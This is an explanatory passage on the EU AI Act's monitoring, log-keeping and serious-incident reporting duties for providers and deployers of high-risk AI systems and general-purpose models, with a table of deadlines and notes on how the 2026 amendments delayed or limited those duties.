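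| Duty | Who has it | Date in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a monitoring system and plan after release (Article 72) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Monitor operation, assign competent human oversight, keep logs (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
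| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |

Amendments in July 2026 postponed deployers' duties under the EU AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives August 2026 as the original date, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the later date for regulated products. Deployers will have to keep logs for at least six months and inform providers and authorities of risks and incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. IAPP notes that the log requirement covers only logs under the deployer's control. A bank that uses an agent on a developer's servers might therefore hold few of the records an investigator would need.

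Providers must still have a monitoring plan, but the law firm Steptoe notes that the Commission no longer has to impose a binding template. Instead, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider normally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, but usually to the Commission's AI Office if the same company made both the model and the system built on it. Until the provider has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Clearing an agent's memory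 could affect that analysis, so an operator should save a copy first.

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities. It places no such duty on a shop that uses one of these models. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes the Article 55 duty as separate from Article 73.

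The reporting and monitoring duties for high-risk systems have less immediate effect than their 2026 dates suggest, because the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The amended law, published on EUR-Lex, also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Any other agent released before the rules take effect could therefore stay outside these duties indefinitely if its design never changes significantly, even if it can't be patched. If an agent can be changed, a major repair might bring it under the Act, which gives its owner a reason not to make the repair.
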